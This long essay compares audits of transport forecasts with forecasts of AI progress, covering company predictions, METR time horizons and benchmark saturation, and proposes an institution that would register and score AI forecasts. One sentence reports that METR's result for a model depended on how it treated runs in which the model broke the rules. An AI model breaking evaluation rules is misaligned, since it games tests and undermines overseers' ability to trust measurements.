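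Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned the web post's prediction into a test. Powerful AI should be able to do practically all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote work at most scientific companies and laboratories, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. In late 2025 Redwood's post gave the prediction about a 6% chance and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. With these probabilities, Anthropic's Brier penalty will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives, while Redwood's will be 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

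Amodei's date has since moved. In January 2026, Amodei still said such systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. By June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. In an interview with Patel, a podcaster, Amodei said progress had gone about as expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", a margin that can equal the full lead time of a two-year forecast.

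### OpenAI's research intern

A company can also declare its own goal met. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was working towards an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

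OpenAI published a good deal of data to support its claim. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and agents succeeded at more tasks than in January. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits "under human direction", but someone who expects an intern to finish a day's work without help would say the goal wasn't met. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left uncertain outcomes out of the published rates. The claim may well be right, but OpenAI set the goal, measured the results and announced the outcome itself.

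### Mostly wrong, or only a little early?

The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 predictions by September 2026, five of which were settled. One was correct, that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were wrong, including all three settled predictions by company leaders. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

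Todd reached nearly the opposite verdict a month later. In Todd's view, company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little", and anyone who took their predictions of six months to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The two verdicts can both be right, because the ledger records whether something happened by the deadline and Todd measures how late it was. If all ten of a forecaster's milestones arrive, but each takes a third longer than forecast, the forecaster scores 0 out of 10 under the ledger's rule but has a pace multiplier of 0.75, the same as the latest figure for *AI 2027*. The ledger's rule is better for someone who has to act by a date, and Todd's is better for someone who wants to correct the next forecast.

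The ledger logs the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than the ones leaders make in ordinary interviews, and three settled cases are far too few for a general verdict on leaders. The ledger's grades also depend on the test chosen for each claim. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and said people should therefore stop training them. The ledger graded this as its fourth miss based on the number of radiologists, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth counts against Hinton's advice, but it doesn't measure whether AI reads scans better than a radiologist.

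Todd's rule is lenient because it allows a prediction up to three times its stated period. That gives Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code until September 2026, by which time it was at least close on Anthropic's own figures. Musk made his prediction about superhuman intelligence in late 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Under Todd's rule it would stay open until about the end of 2027, although the ledger has already marked it as missed.

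## What the transport audits had that AI forecasting lacks

The table sets the five transport cases beside the four AI cases.

| Case | When the forecast is fixed | Archived? | Outcome measure | Who scores | Baseline | Comparable cases | Wait | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rail transit | Two planning stages and the federal grant | Yes, since 2001 | Riders, costs | Sponsors, FTA | None | 10 to 29 per study | About 2 years after opening | Local taxpayers cover overruns |
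| Large samples worldwide | Decision to build | No, researchers had to collect them | Final cost, first-year traffic | Academics | None | 258 for cost, 210 for traffic | Construction plus a year | Usually slight for the forecaster |
| Britain | Official approval | Yes, for major English roads | Cost, traffic, journey times, collisions | National Highways | None | 85 road schemes | 1 to 5 years after opening | Higher uplifts on later projects |
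| Toll roads | Bid or share offer | In investors' documents | Traffic | Rating agency | None | 104 | 1 to 5 years after opening | Default, lawsuits |
| US highways | Planning of the road | Rarely | Traffic counts | Researchers hired by NCHRP | Trend lines, but on other projects | 1,291 | Often 5 years or more | Wrong number of lanes on 5% of segments |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Date of survey | Yes | Judges' rulings on milestones | Outside writers | Shuffled forecasts | 32 milestones | 1 to 50 years | None |
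| AI tournaments and panels | Date of survey | Yes | Test scores, revenue, panel votes | Organisers | "No change" and "the trend continues" | 38 questions, few on AI | Months to decades | Lost prize money |
| AI risk | Date of survey | Yes | Deaths, losses, incidents | Organisers, if anyone | Rarely any | No catastrophes | Years, or for ever | Almost none |
| Scenarios and public predictions | Publication | Scattered | Often chosen afterwards | Often the forecaster | None | 69 in one long record | Months to years | Reputation |

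Transport auditors had three advantages that AI forecasting lacks. A funding decision identified which forecast to score, outsiders could count the traffic, and there were hundreds of similar projects to compare. Better record-keeping alone won't close this gap, because AI forecasting already has better records. Tournament organisers keep every forecast, while the highway researchers had to search through boxes of paper. The organisers also compare forecasts with simple rules, whereas most transport auditors never tried a baseline.

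### Forecasts without a decision

A ridership forecast is part of an application for funding, so an auditor can ask whether a better forecast would have changed the decision. The NCHRP team did this when it converted errors in traffic forecasts into numbers of lanes. Most AI forecasts aren't tied to a particular decision, so nobody knows what any government would have done differently if the median expert had said 2040 instead of 2050.

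Without a decision, it is also unclear which version of a forecast counts. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Publishing every revision is good practice, but it lets admirers and critics pick the version whose accuracy best supports their case.

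The AI Futures Project has also changed what its dates mean. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for political efforts to slow AI down, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. In its August 2026 update, the group settled on forecasting what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. If a government does slow AI down, the new forecasts will go untested, and an auditor can't be sure which assumption the old ones were based on. A funding agency would probably have made the forecasters settle this before they submitted anything.

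### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Railway promoters expected too many passengers, while most outside forecasters of AI expected too little progress. Part of this contrast arises because the promoters were selling something and the outside forecasters were not. The leaders of AI companies, who are also selling something, have mostly given dates that were too early. Incentives can explain the leaders' errors, but they can't explain why superforecasters, who win prizes for accuracy, expected too little progress.

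A changed trend explains more. *METR Time Horizons* reports that, starting in 2024, the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to about three and a half. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the old pace and almost elevenfold at the new one, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have been too low by a factor of three after 12 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising faster at about the same time, so the change was not limited to METR's tasks.

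Some forecasts made after the change had become visible were still far too slow, so the change can't be the whole explanation. One research team measured the time horizon of models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. Even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028. Either the trend changed again or single models can jump well above it, and in both cases a forecaster needs a wider range as well as a faster trend.

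Forecasting questions are often about tests that AI companies are about to work on, which acts like the selection effect in reverse. This probably exaggerates the bias without creating all of it, because forecasters also underestimated revenue, which isn't a test and wasn't chosen for being easy for AI.

Other evidence also suggests that test scores overstate practical progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its capabilities index. Someone who predicted in 2024 that there would be little progress on benchmarks and no AI employees by 2026 would have been wrong about benchmarks but, at this one employer, right about employees.

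Forecasters sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred, even on tests. According to a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% when the scenario *AI 2027* came out. From that starting point, the score had risen only about half as far by August 2025 as the scenario required. Another commenter looked at the scenario's graph and read a time horizon of four hours at 80% success for the end of 2025. The best model in April 2026 managed 1.5 hours.

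Some of the SWE-bench shortfall may come from the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the benchmark's frequently failed tasks reject working code. If so, even a perfect programmer could not be expected to score 100%, and forecasters who expected scores to approach that level were partly wrong about the test rather than about AI.

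### Measures that wear out

A thousand vehicles a day meant the same in 1975 as in 2015, so auditors can compare roads from both years in one table. AI benchmarks seldom stay useful that long. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone reaches, that their scores no longer show which is better. After that, forecasts of modest and of enormous progress may be scored as equally accurate.

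Akhtar and colleagues checked 60 language benchmarks and classed 29 as highly or very highly saturated. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the uncertainty of that gap, and turn the result into an index from 0 to 1:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / uncertainty of the gap

saturation = exp(−*R*²)

To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the two models score 90% and 88%. Treated as 20 questions, the test gets an index of 0.96, or very high saturation. With all 400 questions counted, it gets 0.44, which is only moderate. They report that when they use the full number, just 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of their five categories, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changes. The figure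 of 29 therefore depends heavily on this adjustment.

By the default measure, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. The 43% is more worrying for an auditor, because many AI forecasts look more than two years ahead. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

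METR designed its time horizon to avoid this problem, since tasks can always get longer, but its history shows how a series can still break. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first finds out how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to try it. It then runs the AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

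METR published the first version in March 2025. In January 2026 it replaced this with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). This was an improvement because the old suite had too few hard tasks to measure the newest models. But METR calculated the old version only for models up to November 2025, so a mid-2025 forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 will never have an outcome on the scale the forecaster used.

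The new version also changed other people's forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed the switch to version 1.1 first among their reasons for moving their dates for automated coding earlier, and noted that its trend was faster than the old one. Part of their revision therefore came from better measurement rather than from new AI models. An auditor who didn't know this would overestimate how much events in early 2026 had surprised the forecasters.

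In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less (METR, 2026). After a 20% cut, a forecast of 12 hours that had matched the outcome exactly would be too high, because the outcome would now be 9.6 hours. The change is small when measured in time, because at the recent pace, with horizons doubling every four months, progress makes up 20% in less than six weeks.

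The lack of hard tasks is a much bigger problem. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the same pace it takes more than 14 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By August it had published no figure for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In a post that OpenAI had to approve, METR (2026) found that its result for another model depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model broke the rules. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were calling capabilities relevant to AI R&D "harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

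An auditor can still score part of a forecast when the result is too high to measure precisely. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the time horizon at the end of 2026 would be below about 15 hours. If METR can say only that the horizon is above 16 hours, the auditor can score that probability, but not the 20% chance Cotra gave to a horizon above 40 hours. The auditor also can't tell whether Cotra's January guess of 24 hours or the later guess of over 100 was closer. Traffic counters make errors too, but they don't have this kind of upper limit.

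Longer tasks may not fix this, because the idea of a time horizon becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Cotra, who now works at METR, argues that few tasks are truly a year long. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among ten people, but a large software project is mostly a collection of jobs that each take a few weeks. An AI that can do each job and keep good records might complete the whole project, so an AI with an 80-hour horizon could in practice handle projects of almost any length. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead. That may well be a better measure of difficulty, but it would start another new data series.

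It is also unclear how much practical value a given time horizon represents. Highway engineers know that a freeway lane carries about 2,400 vehicles an hour, so they can work out how many lanes a given amount of traffic needs. Kokotajlo once assumed that AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers, then cut this to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. Partly because of this uncertainty, the AI Futures Project now also extrapolates revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Those measures are more closely tied to practical value, but the speed-up is much harder for outsiders to check.

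### Outcomes that only the company can see

Anyone can count the cars on a road, but an outsider needs an AI company's help to find out how much computing power it uses for research or how much faster its staff work with AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading laboratories are disclosing less, and independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

Suppose somebody forecast in 2025 that AI would at least double the speed of programmers at the leading companies by mid-2026. Respondents to an April 2026 survey at Anthropic said, on average, that AI made coding four times as fast. A METR study found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%, although METR thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling. The forecast is right by the first figure, wrong by the second and exactly at the threshold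 by the third.

The survey can't settle the question. An earlier survey, in September 2025, gave a median of 1.25, but its respondents were chosen from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later figure was a different kind of average. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic survey, used in a risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see.

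METR got much closer in autumn 2026, when its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

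Outsiders can't choose among these numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help competitors. This is a legitimate reason, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but nobody else can redo the work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

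A forecast's score can depend as much on a company's public wording as on its data. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A forecaster who had put the chance of a doubling at 30% would receive a Brier penalty of 0.09 if the auditor relied on the public sentence and 0.49 if the auditor rounded METR's figure to two.

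METR's assessment may have reversed one verdict. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* as too fast on how much AI would speed up AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate, if correct, puts this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In December 2025, the group had moved its forecast dates back, largely because it was cautious about this speed-up. It may therefore have corrected an error it had not made, because the speed-up it needed to observe was happening inside a company.

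Transport auditors also met secrecy. Flyvbjerg's database is private, and National Highways held back finished evaluations for years. But the withheld material was mostly records of forecasts and analyses, and others could still count the traffic itself. The Clem7 investors could find out whether the tunnel had missed its forecast without relying on AECOM.

### Is there a reference class for AI?

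Reference class forecasting needs past cases that resemble the next one. British planners can add 57% to a railway estimate because the next railway will probably go wrong in much the same ways as earlier ones. Sceptics say AI has no such cases. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August forecast asked how anyone can apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to unprecedented events: "Where do you get the base distribution from?" No earlier technology has taken over the work of improving itself, so there is no list of similar cases to rank from best to worst.

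Errors on one kind of AI question don't carry over reliably even to closely related ones, which makes this objection stronger than it may look. On FrontierMath, the Metaculus forecasters' median for the end of 2025 was 65.7%, and the outcome was 40.7%. An auditor who took that as the typical error would multiply the next forecast by 0.62. That would lower the expert panel's forecast for 2030 from 75% to 46%, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026. The two forecasts had different forecasters and deadlines, but planners accept similar differences when they apply overruns from foreign railways to their own projects.

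Near and distant milestones differ even more. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research has accelerated but denies that this shows how soon AI will match top experts at nearly everything. People who expect a long wait usually think the obstacle is outside AI research, such as collecting data on other kinds of work. They could underestimate progress on every benchmark for ten years and still be right about that obstacle, in which case adjusting their long-range dates by their benchmark errors would make those dates less accurate.

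So the sceptics are right that nobody should yet apply a fixed correction to AI forecasts in the way that British planners apply an uplift. But an audit also measures the size and spread of past errors, and those measurements hold whether or not the next AI system resembles the last. If a panel's stated ranges should have contained the outcome half the time but did so only a third of the time, readers have reason to distrust its next ranges. And if a simple trend line beat the panel on the same questions, anyone who used the panel's numbers would have done better to use the trend line.

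These findings help with future forecasts only if something stays the same, and that could be forecasters' habits, such as stating ranges that are too narrow or starting from old data. Those habits may be more stable than AI itself, and the same people answer the panel's questions repeatedly. This argument works well for forecasts of revenue or test scores a year ahead. It helps little with the arrival of superintelligence, which will happen at most once and which no panel has practice forecasting.

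Researchers can test whether AI forecasts have a stable bias. As in the Turkish study of building projects, an auditor could take the average error from one year's questions, correct the next year's forecasts by it and see whether they get closer to the outcomes. Researchers can make a first attempt with AI Digest's surveys for 2025 and 2026 once 2026 ends, though two years dominated by the same few models would still be weak evidence.

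## How an institution to score AI forecasts could work

Somebody has to score an AI panel's forecasts year after year to detect a stable bias in its errors. Three public bodies outside transport score their own forecasts this way, and an institution for AI forecasts could copy much of their routine.

### Three bodies that score their own forecasts

After each hurricane season, the US National Hurricane Center uses all the data it has gathered to work out every storm's position and wind speed at six-hour intervals. It then measures how far its official forecasts were from this "best track". Its baseline is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model based on a storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms. CLIPER5 needs none of the products that forecasters use on the day, so the center can easily run it on old storms.

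In 2025 the centre predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately at every lead time than it had on average in 2020–2024, according to *New Publication*, a summary of the yearly report by the research institute CIRA. Storm strength was harder to forecast that season, which had three Category 5 hurricanes.

A government programme to improve hurricane forecasts uses scores to choose methods. According to NCHRP, the programme has three streams. Established methods produce the official forecasts, and experimental ones run offline. The most promising experiments go into a middle stream, where they make forecasts in real time but without official status. A method moves up only if it beats simpler and cheaper ones. From 2010 to 2014, the programme picked models for the middle stream before every season, as *User-Responsive Diagnostic Forecast Evaluation Approaches* explains. In 2012, models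 that forecast storm tracks had to beat the previous year's best models by 3–4%, according to *2012 Stream 1.5 Activities* (Nance, Brown and colleagues, 2012).

Outsiders can win such a contest. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind model predicted storm tracks better than the centre's official forecasts in preliminary scores for 2025. The centre was already evaluating the model that season.

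Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the government's economic forecasts and has a legal duty to assess their accuracy at least once a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three forecasts of government borrowing in 2024–25 with the actual figure (all in billions of pounds, rounded):

| Forecast made | Forecast borrowing | Effect of the error in spending | Effect of the error in tax and other receipts | Actual borrowing |
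|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 116 | +216 | −180 | 152 |
| March 2023 | 85 | +101 | −35 | 152 |
| March 2024 | 87 | +64 | 0 | 152 |

The oldest forecast came closest, but only because two very large errors nearly cancelled out. It was a scenario that the budget office scored in place of its official forecast from March 2020. The substitution is reasonable because the official forecast came out just before the first lockdown, but choosing a forecast after the event can make the forecaster look more accurate than it was. To address this, the office also publishes the figures for the March 2020 forecast in separate tables.

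The U.S. Energy Information Administration compares its long-range projections with events less regularly. It used to do so every two years, according to an older text that Energy Bulletin reposted. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) came out in March 2026 with no date for the next one. American energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s, although successive editions of the *Outlook* projected growth. Wind and solar power grew faster than projected, partly because the projections assume that current laws stay the same. They therefore assumed that tax credits for wind and solar would expire on schedule, but Congress kept extending them. A projection under current law can help a legislator decide whether to renew a tax credit, but anyone who reads it as a plain forecast will keep underestimating wind and solar if Congress keeps extending the credits.

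The 2026 edition also replaced the tables of percentage errors with charts. The charts are easier to read, but to compare them with earlier editions, readers have to calculate the errors from a data file.

### Registering a forecast

An institution to score AI forecasts would start with a public register. A good example of an entry is a developer's estimate of when its models will reach a higher risk tier, which the EU's code of practice calls for. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with the code, has a section for these estimates. A model reaches one of the template's cyberattack tiers when it succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take a median expert eight hours.

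Suppose an invented developer has just passed that tier, and its next one is at 40 hours. On January 11, 2027 it registers this forecast:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By December 31, 2027 the developer will have a model, released or not, with a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours on hacking tasks |
| Probability | 40%, if no new law limits training |
| Chance of such a law | 5% |
| Median forecast | 32 hours |
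| Starting value | 8 hours, measured in December 2026 |
| Test | Version 1 of a named set of tasks, run by an outside evaluator; the central estimate counts; tasks whose solutions the model saw in training do not |
| Main assumption | The developer triples its computing power for training |
| Purpose | To show when the developer will need stronger safeguards against hacking |

Each entry prevents a particular argument later. Without "released or not", the developer could withhold a model until January and call the forecast wrong. Giving a separate probability for a new law avoids the problem with the energy projections. If a law does stop training, the judges will score the 5% and record the 40% as untested. People also game the wording of questions, as Alexander (2026) complains about prediction markets in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If the wording turns out to have a loophole, the line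 about purpose lets judges ask which reading fits that purpose.

Some forecasters will respond to a register by becoming vaguer, and nobody can stop a chief executive from saying that something "may" happen. But the institution could write a scorable version of any prominent prediction, as Redwood Research did for Anthropic's, and give the author 30 days to correct it. If the author refuses, the register would list the prediction as unscorable, and regulators and funders could then decline to rely on it.

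### What happens to forecasts under the EU code

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. As Samwald and colleagues set out, the estimates may draw on surveys and on forecasts that several developers make together. Joint forecasts would make it easier to compare companies, but the companies could also all share one wrong assumption, as Danish road planners did.

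Developers must send the EU's AI Office each version of their safety framework, including the estimates, within five business days of its approval. Updates include a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. The AI Office therefore receives everything it needs for a forecast archive, much like the one American transit agencies had to build before construction. However, the code does not require developers to compare old estimates with events, and it does not bind the AI Office. The ten-year record-keeping rule covers descriptions of models, their tests and their safeguards, but does not mention superseded estimates.

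The public may never see the estimates. Developers have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information, which could easily include the date they expect the next big jump in capability.

Sealed registration would be a fair compromise, because it keeps the forecast secret while the secret is valuable and still stops the developer from rewriting it unnoticed. The developer would first publish a digital fingerprint of the forecast file, then release the text two years later. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The file must include a random string, or outsiders could find the forecast by computing the fingerprint of every likely number.

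Developers also define their own tiers and can redefine them. The register should therefore keep the old definition and score the forecast against it. Otherwise the forecast could disappear, as the one on persuasion did when OpenAI dropped that category.

### Deciding what happened

The judges should be people with no stake in the answer. World Monitor, a website that publishes AI-generated forecasts of world events, shows what can go wrong when the same operation makes and scores the forecasts. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, its founder, Habib (2026), published a scorecard in July 2026 with a Brier score of 0.202 for 32 forecasts. An audit in October found that the software had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that should have settled them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some at a later probability than the one first published.

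Habib withdrew the figures and left the article up with corrections. But the score would have meant little even if the software had worked. The site reported that it had thrown out 92 of 124 finished forecasts because they were too vague to judge, and nobody knows how else the remaining 32 differed from those.

AI can do this work better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write about 14,000 questions from news articles and company reports, then filter them down to 1,499. Months later, three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth joined for the 131 questions where the first three disagreed. A human expert checked 100 rulings at random and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have thrown out. From this sample, the error rate could be about 2%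 to 10%.

The AI judges were too reluctant to reject questions. The first three would not have rejected any of the 1,499, because they tended to trust search results without checking whether the question allowed the source. The human rejected three in the sample of 100. That 3% rate is still a good result for the AI question writers, since Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. But outside experts who read 149 of the AI-written questions marked 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so the true advantage may be smaller. The researchers also work for FutureSearch, which makes AI forecasting tools. Few of the questions concerned technology.

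Even a small share of wrong rulings can noticeably change a forecaster's score. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to events that happen 10% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.090. If the judges get two rulings in 100 backwards, it rises to 0.103. That increase is almost as large as the 0.015 gap between the scores of two leading AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, in the same study. Wrong rulings affect both models, so they distort the ranking less than the scores, but readers need accurate scores to judge how good a forecaster is.

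A sensible arrangement would have AI agents rule on each forecast first and send people the cases where the agents disagree. People would also check a random sample of the remaining cases and every case where a very confident forecast appears to have failed, because one wrong ruling on such a forecast can add 0.8 to a penalty.

This also answers most of the objection about cost. A careful human ruling took 13 minutes on average, so all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours, and the 131 disputed ones about 28 hours. Collecting forecasts costs more. If every expert who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel collected the full payment, payments would total $678,000 a year. The expensive rulings are those that need a new measurement, such as the one in the sample forecast.

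In January 2028 the outside evaluator tests the developer's best model and gets a time horizon of 43 hours. No new law has limited training, so the three judges rule that the event happened.

### Scoring it against baselines

The institution would have fixed its baselines on the day of registration. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every five months. At that pace, 8 hours becomes about 42 hours after a year, and past deviations from the trend give a 55% chance of reaching 40. These are the Brier penalties for either ruling:

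| Forecast | Probability | Penalty if it happened | Penalty if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| "The trend continues" | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "No change" | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The developer did worse than the trend, with a skill of about −0.8. This result becomes informative only when the institution combines it with results from hundreds of other questions.

Forecasters who know this might fill their record with safe questions. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance that Google will still exist next year gets a nearly perfect score, but the "no change" baseline does too, so the forecaster shows no skill. A cleverer trick is to choose questions where the baseline does badly, such as "no change" for a test score that doubles every few months. Forecasters therefore shouldn't choose the questions or the baselines. The institution could set a common list every quarter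 and score a skipped question as if the forecaster had copied the baseline.

Metaculus uses another remedy in its tournaments for AI forecasters. It ranks them by the sum of their scores relative to other participants, so a good average on a few questions isn't enough to rank high. In spring 2026, two AI systems had averages that would have put them in the top five, but one answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st, and the other answered 137 and finished 21st.

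### An AI forecaster as a baseline

An AI forecaster could cheaply answer every registered question on the day it opens. Several AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions that autumn, which would answer this objection.

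Metaculus compares AI with people on the same questions at the same time, which is a stricter test. In spring 2026, the combined forecast of the top AI systems scored 1.25 points below that of ten professionals on 99 questions, a gap that could easily be chance. In the previous contest, in 2025, the gap was 20 points. In 2026, nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus competition that August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents, but describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

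A simple baseline can still be hard for AI to beat. On some ForecastBench questions, entrants receive the current price from a prediction market and could just copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the 527 entrants tested scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of entrants. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by luck, even if all of them were only as good as the price.

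We can also learn little from this evidence about forecasts of AI itself. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If the 2026 proofs count, the penalty for that forecast is 0.90. AI forecasters have presumably read much the same commentary as human ones and may share their mistakes. The sample forecast is also conditional, and AI forecasters were significantly worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

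The institution should therefore treat an AI forecaster as the hurricane programme treats a promising experiment. It would record the AI's forecasts in real time and make them official only after they had beaten the trend on questions about AI. Testing it on old questions would be quicker, but an AI system may have already seen the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust several claims that AI beats superforecasters. The institution should also use models from more than one company, since any single model would sometimes be forecasting its own maker's success.

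### The report and the appeal

Once a year, the institution would publish each forecast in its original wording, with its first probability, the ruling and the baselines. It would also report how many forecasts the judges threw out or recorded as untested. It should publish the error of each forecast too, as the National Hurricane Center does for its forecasts back to 1970. If the format changes, the institution should keep publishing the old tables beside the new ones for a few years.

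The British budget office gives the Treasury its finished report two working days before publication. AI companies could get a similar preview to point out trade secrets, provided that they can't change the findings and that the report marks any omissions. The report should also make clear that a bad score is not an accusation. Forecasters who fear being sued over honest errors may stop forecasting, as AECOM reportedly did for Australian toll roads.

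Anyone could appeal a ruling within 60 days, and new judges would hear the case. They could correct the facts but not change the question. In the sample case, the developer says its model had seen the solutions to some of the hacking tasks during training. The evaluator confirms this, repeats the calculation without those tasks and gets 37 hours. The registered rule excludes those tasks, so the new judges decide the event did not happen.

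The developer's penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and its skill against the trend rises from −0.8 to about +0.5. A forecast of "no change" now scores best, although the time horizon grew more than fourfold. The report should print both rulings and the median forecast of 32 hours, because readers learn more from the median than from a yes or no so close to the threshold.

This result also postpones the stronger safeguards, which gave the developer a second reason to want it. An appeal that relies on facts only the company knows should therefore fail unless the evaluator can check them in the training data. The institution should also publish how many appeals succeed and who brought them, because if companies win often and critics hardly ever do, something is probably wrong with the judges.

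### Finding out why a forecast missed

A score doesn't show why a forecast was wrong, so the institution would study some forecasts in detail. It should pick a few of the largest misses and a random sample of the rest, because a forecast can be nearly right for the wrong reasons.

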